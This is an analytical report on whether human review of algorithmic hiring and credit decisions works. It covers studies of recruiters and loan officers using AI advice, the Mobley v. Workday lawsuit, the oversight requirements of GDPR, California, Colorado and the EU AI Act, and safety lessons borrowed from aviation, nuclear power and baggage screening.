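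In data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the hires, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. They conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes.

The records do not include job offers, which weakens this conclusion somewhat. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data show an exception the manager did not choose. Some managers may also have had unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues tried to account for both problems, but only an experiment that gave some managers more freedom than others could rule them out. The result also compares managers with one another, so it does not mean that every exception was a mistake.

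### What a recruiter can add

The jobs in that study suited a standard test because they were uniform and workers did them alone. A recruiter's judgement should be more useful when the job is unusual or an interview can bring out facts that are not in the file. Dell'Acqua's results give some support for this. With the weaker AI, recruiters who reported considerable experience did better than less experienced ones. He takes this as a sign that experts add useful information when they depart from the AI's advice. With the better AI, however, the experienced recruiters did worse.

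Employers can also use software to collect information and leave the judgement to people. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

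The AI-led interviews resulted in 12 per cent more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted that they would do worse. One possible explanation is that the AI drew out more relevant information from applicants. The experiment did not test whether the recruiters' final decisions were better than an algorithm's would have been, because people made them in all three groups. But this arrangement avoids the problem of unseen rejections, provided that a recruiter actually evaluates each interview. Software that withholds a recommendation when an interview answer contains too little evidence, as in the study by Alsayed, also depends on someone then reviewing the case.

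### Why recruiters rarely learn from their mistakes

A recruiter who fills 30 jobs a year, each with 400 applicants, can find out how well the 30 people hired do the job, but never learns how the 11,970 rejected applicants would have performed.

Even that information arrives late. In the firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied, half of the workers stayed for more than three months, and in a professional job it may take a year to tell whether someone is good at it. Performance also depends on training, colleagues and the manager, whereas a lender has a clear record of whether a borrower repaid. If the recruiter overrode the ranking for six of the 30 hires and two of those six left early, nobody could tell whether the recruiter had judged poorly or been unlucky.

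Information about how a hire turns out often goes to someone other than the person who made the decision. The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study probably did not supervise the people they hired. At Jobindex, recruiters rarely learn who got the job. They can see whether the people they contacted responded positively, but 71 per cent of those people did not respond at all. Professionals in the Commission's study complained that without feedback they could not judge either their own decisions or the AI's.

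Pymetrics trained its hiring models on people the employer had already hired, and Jobindex trained its algorithm on how candidates responded to recruiters. A good applicant whom an employer rejects never becomes an example of a successful employee, so the next version of the model may repeat the mistake.

### Mobley v. Workday

If software ranks applicants and a recruiter opens only the top files, it is unclear who rejected the rest. A US lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, raises this question. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

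Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, allowed the main claims to continue but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if the employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. She distinguished software that merely applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

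In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. This lets other applicants aged 40 or over join if they applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were not recommended. Workday objected that its customers use the software in different ways, but the judge found the applicants had enough in common because they had all faced its recommendation system. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

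The speed of Mobley's night-time rejection suggests that no person read his application, but it does not show why he was rejected. He might have failed a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, or a model might have scored him too low. To tell which, a court would need records of what the software recommended, which rules the employer had set, and whether anyone opened the application before the rejection went out. An employer would need the same records to show that its recruiters make the decisions, including records for applicants the recruiters never saw.

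## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Records of who opened an application matter because several laws treat a decision differently depending on whether a person really made it. If a recruiter or loan officer merely confirmed the software's decision, the employer or bank may owe the applicant an explanation, a human review or both.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. Automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the GDPR's examples. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

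Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk to confirm every refusal. Human review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

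The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the bureau could deny having made any decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

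A score may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer signs the refusal. The judgment does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A bank whose officers approve one low-scoring applicant in five would be harder to classify.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can specify by regulation what meets that test.

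California has a more detailed test in its regulations on automated decision-making technology. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, according to National Law Review's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside them if a human reviewer:

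- knows how to interpret and use the software's output;
- reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar opportunity. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Under rules the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026, a score or ranking is presumed to have had that influence if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), lets an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information besides the score, and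 had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

In a hiring example in the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if the manager simply hires the person at the top of the list. Rebuttal would also be very difficult if a log showed that a manager rejected 60 people in four minutes, an average of four seconds each.

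The EDPS had suggested something similar in its 2025 report, though it offered no legal interpretation. It wants organisations to presume that decisions are automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about each suspect but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS cites the researcher Ben Wagner's term for such arrangements, "quasi-automation".

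Applied to the earlier vacancy with 400 applicants, the laws would probably work as follows.

| Law | A recruiter sees the scores but studies every application | A recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects the other 380 unread |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Outside, unless the recruiter relies heavily on the scores | Covered |
| UK Act of 2025 | Outside | Covered |
| California's regulations | Outside, if the recruiter passes all three parts of the test | Covered |
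| Colorado's Act | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered |

California's regulations also apply only to larger businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data. Colorado's Act has no size threshold and covers non-profit organisations too.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act covers both recruiters in the table because it regulates the software, whoever makes the final decision. It classes systems for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can:

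- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The employer or bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

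Article 14 is stronger on the powers a reviewer must have than on how well the reviewer must use them. A provider can build an override button without anyone measuring whether recruiters notice when they should press it. The duty on automation bias is particularly weak, because explaining the bias to Skitka's students beforehand only partly helped them.

The reviewer also needs information that the employer may not have. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the AI Act's requirements into questions for developers of recruitment software. They focused on a developer that builds on another company's language model. The developer must meet the high-risk requirements but may lack technical details that only the model's supplier has. The employer then receives incomplete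 information too, and its recruiters may struggle to oversee the system.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is much more specific about working conditions. It suggests that organisations set a maximum workload for each shift, give overseers no other tasks during reviews, and include the power to override in the job description. It also suggests that overseers be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, it suggests that more than one person review the case independently, with a documented way to settle disagreements.

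Other items on the checklist would produce evidence about whether the review works. They include measuring how many errors overseers detect, periodically testing how they decide without the system, inserting simulated anomalies, and auditing a sample of past decisions, for example 10 per cent. The sample should include favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, so that it covers wrongful approvals, which no applicant complains about. The EDPS adds that a system needing frequent human correction is badly designed and should not be used until it is fixed.

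The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and does not establish whether they comply with the law. A bank or employer could adopt it, but has no duty to.

Under Colorado's Act, the person who reviews a decision after a complaint must have training, access to the relevant evidence and the authority to change the result, and must not simply default to the software's output, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). The software's developer must supply instructions for human review and a description of the system's known limitations.

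### A rejected applicant in Colorado

Suppose the applicant ranked 200th out of 400 is a Denver resident, and the employer rejects her on 1 March 2027. The recruiter opened only the top 20 applications, so the employer has no independent review of hers to rebut the presumption. If the employer takes all the time the Act and the adopted rules allow, and the applicant asks for more information before requesting a review, the case could run as follows.

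| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The employer rejects the applicant | |
| 31 March | It sends her a disclosure about the decision | 30 days after the decision |
| 5 April | She asks for more information | |
| 20 April | The employer answers | 15 days after her request |
| 22 April | She asks for a human review | |
| 2 May | The employer confirms her request | 10 days after her request |
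| 6 June | It finishes the review | 45 days after her request |

The process takes 97 days. If she asked for a review on the day the disclosure arrived, it would still take up to 75 days, and by then the employer may well have filled the job. The Act entitles her to have the decision reconsidered, but it does not require the employer to keep the job open.

The disclosure must explain in plain language what part the software played. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require an employer to give the main reasons for its decision, not just cite its internal standards. If one of those reasons was a score, the employer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a candidate that an automated score counted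 equally with the scores from her interviewers.

With that information, the applicant might discover that the software misread two dates on her CV and recorded a three-year gap. She can have the dates corrected because the Act covers factual errors in personal data. The Act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction, so she needs the human review to challenge the ranking.

Staney reports that under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in that review. A recruiter therefore has to read her application without an AI summary or a second automated score. This removes one source of automation bias, but it relies on human judgement that may be less accurate. The ban makes the most sense when the complaint concerns something the software misread or never received, such as the false gap in this applicant's record.

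The employer may be able to refuse the review altogether, because the Act requires one only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". Venable points out that the Act does not define this phrase. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft started from a presumption in favour of review and listed factors for deciding what was commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also set out when a company can decline. How much the right helps applicants for high-volume jobs will depend heavily on how the attorney general interprets this limit.

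Someone refused a loan can use the same process, in addition to receiving the federal credit notice described earlier. The adopted rules also apply to loan servicing and debt collection, so they cover some decisions about people who already have a loan.

### When Colorado can enforce its rules

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final in early December. Enforcement is also on hold because of a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI sued in April over the 2024 law that SB 26-189 has since replaced.

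The hold also applies to the replacement and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI will not file that request until 28 days after the attorney general completes the rules, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026). Even if the 28 days began on 19 November and the judge ruled on the day of filing, the hold would last until 31 December.

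Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and applicants gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if correction is possible (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). An employer that broke the law on the Act's first day in force could therefore avoid a case until at least early March 2027 by correcting the problem. Existing discrimination laws still apply, and the Act sets out how courts should divide fault between an employer and its software supplier in such cases. *Mobley v. Workday* also raises the question of a supplier's liability.

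### What applicants can demand elsewhere

California requires a business either to let people opt out of the automated decision in advance and use another process, or to let them appeal afterwards to a person with the authority to overturn it. But according to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer need not offer either option in hiring if it uses the software solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

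Many CV-ranking tools could fit that description, so a rejected applicant in California may have no right to appeal to a human. The exception depends on the software working properly, which the applicant is likely to dispute. Applicants can still ask for information about the decision, including the software's output and how the business used it. An applicant could learn, for example, that her score rested on a false employment gap.

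Under the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision based on a contract or consent can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce their result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be adequate. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

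The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It does not give applicants a right to a second decision by a person. A rejected candidate who wants one must rely on the GDPR, which requires showing that the original decision was solely automated.

A 2025 reform made it easier for UK organisations to make significant decisions without human involvement. Previously, an organisation generally needed a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent to do so. It can now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. In practice, the reform shifts protection from before the decision to after it, which helps only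 people who notice a mistake and complain.

### Whether a duty to review is worth its cost

Business groups object to Colorado's timetable as well as its content. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The Chamber pointed out that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind him later. It also complained that his department had published no estimate of the costs.

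The time an employer spends on human review depends largely on how many people ask for it. If 5 per cent of the 380 unread applicants asked and each review took half an hour, the employer would need nine and a half hours for that vacancy. If half of them asked, it would need 95. Nobody yet knows how many would ask, so the Chamber's request for an estimate is reasonable. An employer could reduce the number of requests by explaining its rejections better.

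The Chamber's other main objection was to the presumption of influence, which in the October draft applied when the decision matched the software's output. The Chamber argued that this penalised a recruiter who had independently reached the same correct answer. The Chamber is right that agreement alone does not show that the recruiter relied on the software. But an applicant cannot find out what a recruiter read or for how long, and the employer can record it, so there is a good case for making the employer supply the evidence.

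Under the adopted rules, a decision that went against the software's output counts as evidence for the employer. This could encourage employers to override good recommendations just to prove they can. If the software is much more accurate than the recruiter, most of those overrides will be wrong. Evidence of what the recruiter examined is a better sign of a real review.

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) wanted a threshold closer to California's, with a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act if a person keeps full authority over the decision. That would be simpler for employers, but it would also exempt the arrangement in which human review most easily becomes a formality, as it did for the Polish employment advisers, who had full authority on paper.

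Consumer groups think the drafts were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling the October draft a positive step that still let companies evade responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who also commented on the draft, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people can use a right to review only if they can identify the grounds for the decision and investigate what might be wrong with them. Thornhill also wants companies to record what the reviewer considered.

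Some scholars doubt that requiring human review improves decisions. Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen appeared earlier, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. *Humans in the Loop*, the *Vanderbilt Law Review* article, warns that a system that pairs people with machines can combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility.

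The evidence from hiring and lending supports much of this criticism, at least for people who routinely approve a machine's recommendations. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment did not correct biased advice, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse than the better AI alone. A review at the applicant's request is different because the applicant can point to the error and supply new evidence, such as a hospital letter that explains a borrower's missed payments. None of those experiments tested that kind of review, so they cannot show that it would fail.

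Colorado's requirement to keep compliance records for at least three years could help to settle the question. Regulators could count how many reviews changed the original decision, though the count alone would be hard to interpret. If reviewers reversed only 2 per cent of rejections, the software might be making few mistakes, or the reviewers might be confirming whatever it decided. An independent check of a sample of the same files would help to show which explanation is right.

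The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen recruitment as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. In these yearly actions, participating national authorities examine the same subject and pool their findings.

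## Which safety designs carry over to credit and hiring

Laws on automated decisions give reviewers powers but mostly leave lenders and employers to work out how to make reviews effective. The aviation and nuclear industries have worked on that problem for decades. How much of their experience is useful in credit and hiring depends on how the settings differ.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Credit | Hiring |
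|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours after an automatic shutdown | Days in law, often minutes per file | Days or weeks in law, often minutes or nothing per application |
| Expertise | Licensed, with regular simulator practice | Licensed for a particular plant, with regular simulator practice | Mostly training by the employer | Varies widely |
| Feedback | Instruments show the result almost at once | Instruments show the result within minutes | Repayment record after months, for approved loans only | Job performance after months, for people hired only |
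| Reversibility | Good until time or height runs out | A shutdown is safe only if cooling continues | A refusal is reversible until the purchase falls through | Poor once someone else accepts the job |
| Cases per overseer | One aircraft | Usually one reactor | Dozens of files a day | Hundreds of applications per vacancy |
| Who bears the harm | Crew, passengers and people below | Staff, neighbours and the plant's owner | The applicant if wrongly refused, the lender if the borrower defaults | The applicant if wrongly rejected, the employer if the hire goes badly |

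A pilot may have only seconds to act but shares the risk and sees the result. A loan officer or recruiter may legally have days to review a decision but only minutes in practice. They bear little of the harm from a mistake and rarely learn whether a refusal was wrong. Pilots therefore have strong reasons to check the automation. Loan officers and recruiters lack those reasons, so a bank has to supply them some other way.

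Reviewers can set a file aside while they phone the applicant or ask a colleague, whereas an airline can't give a crew more time at 500 feet. If reviewers don't have time to do this, it is usually because their employer has given them too many files, and a lender can fix that by hiring more staff.

### Showing what decided the case

The flight mode annunciator shows pilots which modes are controlling the aircraft. A lender could similarly put a line at the top of each file showing whether a policy rule or the score led to the refusal, and which factor mattered most. An officer who reads "debt payments are 43 per cent of income, limit 40" knows to check the income figure, and knows that a hospital letter explaining missed payments would not help that applicant.

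Thornhill's comment on Colorado's draft rules, published by Contestability, gives an example from hiring. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. An applicant who is told that the record showed four months of relevant experience and that the employer required twelve can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion. The recruiter could check the same things before the rejection goes out.

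A display can also show when the software is working in poor conditions. Gaube and colleagues describe a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Bad audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower the rating. In their example, the hiring manager has a tool that warns of poor audio and high error rates. The tool is a close equivalent of the cockpit display because it shows the manager when not to rely on the rating.

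Explaining the score is less promising. A complex model's score may have no single deciding factor, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. Cecil and colleagues (2024, cited by Gaube and colleagues) tested explanations in a personnel selection task and found that they did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice.

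New evidence seems to help more than an explanation. In *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw a report on an AI-led interview, while others saw only CVs. The candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report were substantially more likely to pass a final blind interview. The report revealed skills that the CVs did not show, so the experiment does not test whether explaining a score would have the same effect.

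### Limiting referrals to what reviewers can handle

Engineers who prioritise alarms ask what the operator should do when each one sounds. A lender can likewise ask what the reviewer should do for each reason the system refers a case. If the system refers everyone who has recently moved house but the reviewer has nothing to check, the lender should drop that rule.

The lender can then cap the number of files each reviewer handles per day. A reviewer who has 400 minutes a day and needs ten minutes per file can handle 40. The lender also has to decide in advance whether the 41st file waits until the next day, goes to a colleague or gets an automatic decision. Loan applications can usually wait, so a cap should work better in a bank than in a control room, where alarms keep coming.

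In hiring, capping how many applications a recruiter reads can make things worse, because such a limit is already why most go unread.

Besides a limit on workload, the EDPS suggests "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions, and rotating staff between tasks so they don't review out of habit. None of the lending or hiring studies described so far tested a workload limit. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese small-business lender whose officers added less value at peak hours. This suggests that workload matters but doesn't show where to set the limit.

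### Training with planted test cases

Simulator training shows crews failures they may never meet at work. Loan officers could practise on old files with known errors, but practice sessions reveal little about how they review the fortieth file of the day. To check that, the lender can plant test cases in the real queue.

Airport security already tests screeners with fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require these systems, and airports also use the results to find screeners who miss too many threats. Baggage screening is more like loan review than flying is, because screeners and loan reviewers both check one item after another for something rare.

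The planted images sometimes look unrealistic, which may make the tests less useful. Loan officers might likewise learn to recognise invented applicants. To avoid this, a bank could take an application from a borrower who repaid, change the identifying details, add someone else's default to the credit record and let the system decline it. The bank can tell the officer the right answer as soon as the officer has reviewed the file. No real applicant is waiting for the decision, but the bank must remove the file before it reaches the lending records.

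Human oversight is harder to test in hiring because employers rarely know who would have done a job well. They can plant factual errors, such as a misread date that creates a false career gap, and check whether reviewers catch them. But they can't test whether reviewers notice a good candidate the system has underrated unless they have an independent measure of ability, such as the mathematics scores in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

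### A planted-case audit

Suppose a bank inserts 200 wrong denials into its review queue and the officers catch 120. They have detected 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.068, or about 7 percentage points

The officers therefore probably catch between 53 and 67 per cent of errors of this type. That is enough to reject any claim that they catch nearly all of them, but it does not show that their reviews do more good than harm, because an officer who overturned 60 per cent of all files at random would catch the same share.

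*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of a screening decision, depending on whether a threat is present and whether the screener reports one. To fill in all four, the bank also has to plant denials that it knows are correct. Suppose it plants 200 and gets these results:

| Planted cases | Overturned | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
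| 200 wrong denials | 120 | 80 |
| 200 correct denials | 30 | 170 |

The officers overturn 15 per cent of correct denials. If 2 per cent of the bank's real denials are wrong, 10,000 denials include 200 errors, of which the officers would correct 120. They would also overturn 1,470 of the 9,800 correct denials. Their reviews would be worthwhile only if the benefit of correcting a wrong denial were more than 12 times the harm of overturning a correct one.

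The audit may also overstate how many errors reviewers catch if it makes errors too common, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, this is partly because they look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and they also raise fewer false alarms.

The bank can reduce this problem by spreading out the wrong denials. If they make up 1 per cent of the queue, reviewers would have to check 20,000 files to see 200 wrong denials, which would take 25 working days at 800 reviews a day.

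The result measures the department's performance and is a poor guide to any individual officer's. An officer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors also scores 60 per cent, but with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the bank should not discipline or promote anyone based on that score. The audit also does not cover errors that nobody thought to plant, or refusals that never reach a reviewer.

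*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people working alone, people who see an AI prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence. The bank could do this by varying what officers see on the planted files. If officers caught 80 per cent of these files with the score hidden and 60 per cent with it shown, the score would be impairing their judgement. The review also recommends checking whether people defer to the system more for some groups of applicants, which the bank could test with pairs of files that differ only in the name.

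### A second look before the score appears

The shift technical adviser gives a US nuclear plant an independent second opinion. In a bank, a second officer could similarly read a file and record a provisional decision before seeing the software's score.

There is some evidence that the order matters. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read background information and then estimated a quantity. They saw a misleading number either before or after the information. On average, the estimates were 51 per cent of the way from that number to the true value when people saw the number first, and 68 per cent when they saw it after the information. The task had nothing to do with lending, so the size of the effect may be different there.

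Making a decision before seeing the machine's output does not remove the machine's influence. The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues made their own estimates first but still moved towards the AI's figure, whether this made their answers better or worse. Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn, which may be why the US Military Academy participants rejected correct advice. Even so, recording the first decision lets the bank see when the score changed an officer's mind and, for loans it makes, whether the change was an improvement.

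Reviewing time is the main obstacle in hiring. Reading all 400 applications at three minutes each would take 20 hours, but reading a random 40 of the 380 below the cut would take two. If the recruiter found four suitable people among the 40, the employer could estimate that the system had ranked about 38 suitable people below the cut. With such a small sample, the true number could easily be anywhere from 15 to 90, but even 15 would be worth investigating.

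### Confidential incident reports

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System removes the names of pilots and controllers before it shares their reports. A similar scheme in hiring might collect reports that a vendor's software misreads career breaks. It would be particularly useful where many employers use the same vendor, since each sees only a few of the errors.

A pilot usually knows when the aircraft has missed its altitude, but a recruiter who confirms a wrongful rejection has no incident to report. A reporting scheme would therefore mostly collect errors that somebody had already caught. Reports could also become evidence in a discrimination case such as *Mobley v. Workday*. Companies would want legal protection before encouraging their staff to report, and that protection could keep evidence from applicants.

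The EDPS recommends investigating the root causes of failures instead of blaming individuals, and using the lessons in training, but its checklist does not include a confidential reporting scheme. The case for such a scheme in credit or hiring rests only on an analogy with aviation. A company can at least make internal reporting clearer. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in their hiring example, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

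### Licences and the authority to stop

A reactor operator has to pass an examination and can shut the reactor down. In credit and hiring, the examination would be harder to copy than the shutdown power. A bank could test its loan officers by planting test files among real applications, but recruiters have no agreed set of right answers, so a licence to review CVs would mean little.

Authority to stop the software should carry over more easily, because pausing a credit model only delays loans, while a reactor still needs cooling after it is shut down. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, controllers and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning tool. In their hiring example, however, the manager can ignore the software's rating of an applicant, but only technicians and compliance officers can stop the system.

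Restricting who can stop the system makes sense because a manager who sees a few odd ratings can't tell a fault from a coincidence. But it means that the people who read applications have to persuade someone else to act. A compromise would be to pause automatic rejections whenever two reviewers independently report the same fault, until a technician has checked it.

An employer can also make the authority useless by punishing anyone who uses it. Reactor operators are licensed by a regulator, while most recruiters answer only to their employer. The EDPS recommends protection from reprisals, but nobody has tested whether a promise in a company policy would be enough, so the comparison with nuclear power is again only an analogy.

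### Why one session can mislead

Many experiments on AI advice last an hour or less, but a loan officer may use the same system for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system.

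They separate four effects, which the following invented figures illustrate. All the decisions take place in the sixth month of a trial.

| Officer's experience of the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never used it | 80 per cent |
| Is using it for the first time | 86 per cent |
| Has used it for six months | 78 per cent |
| Used it until now, but has just lost access | 75 per cent |

The immediate effect is a gain of 6 percentage points (86 − 80). The habituation effect, from getting used to the AI, is a loss of 8 points (78 − 86). These add up to the global effect, a loss of 2 points compared with never having had the AI. The officers have also become worse at deciding alone, and this skilling effect is a loss of 5 points (75 − 80). A one-session experiment would measure only the 6-point gain. In other cases, such an experiment could underestimate the AI's benefit, because some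 people may do badly at first and then learn when to trust the advice.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would give some people the AI throughout, withhold it from others, and have the rest start or stop using it at different times. A year-long trial with monthly steps has 24 such schedules, so it needs at least 24 officers. Useful precision can take many more. In one simulation, the design needed at least 175 people to estimate the average global effect better than randomising each decision when people's reliance on the AI grew quickly, and about 3,700 when it grew slowly. A single lender could rarely run a trial that large, though a software vendor with many customers might. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and that colleagues do not influence one another. The second assumption is unlikely to hold in a busy office.

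Short experiments also leave out much of what an organisation does. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: a person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to get better results than either would alone. An hour-long experiment with a set of files can test error detection, but not whether a recruiter's complaint leads a technician to retrain the system, or whether fewer applicants come to harm over a year. The framework has had only a limited trial. Gaube and colleagues applied its template to four example domains, which shows that people can use it to plan oversight but doesn't show that the resulting oversight reduces harm.

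### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2021, preprint) argues that requiring human oversight makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and helps vendors and agencies avoid responsibility, since they can blame the overseer for any harm.

Green therefore wants to move responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to present its case, including evidence that human oversight works, and get approval through a democratic public review. Poor oversight would count as a reason not to use the algorithm, so the agency could not respond by removing the human and letting the software decide alone.

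Walter (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, and recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm. *From human in the loop to institutional oversight* extends the argument to courts and holds that judges should not be solely responsible for overseeing AI.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, takes up the same criticism but examines how system design, the overseer's abilities and working conditions could make oversight effective. On this view, the failure of overworked Polish employment advisers is weak evidence about what well-equipped reviewers could do. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks oversight can never work, but someone still has to show that better-equipped reviewers catch more errors.

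A more practical objection is that institutions may be unable to get the evidence before they use the system. Habituation takes months to appear, and there is no agreed measure of a fair hiring decision. A lender could start by running the model without acting on its output, then introduce it for some officers and use planted cases to track their performance. This would limit the harm while the lender gathers evidence, although it would not settle every question in advance.

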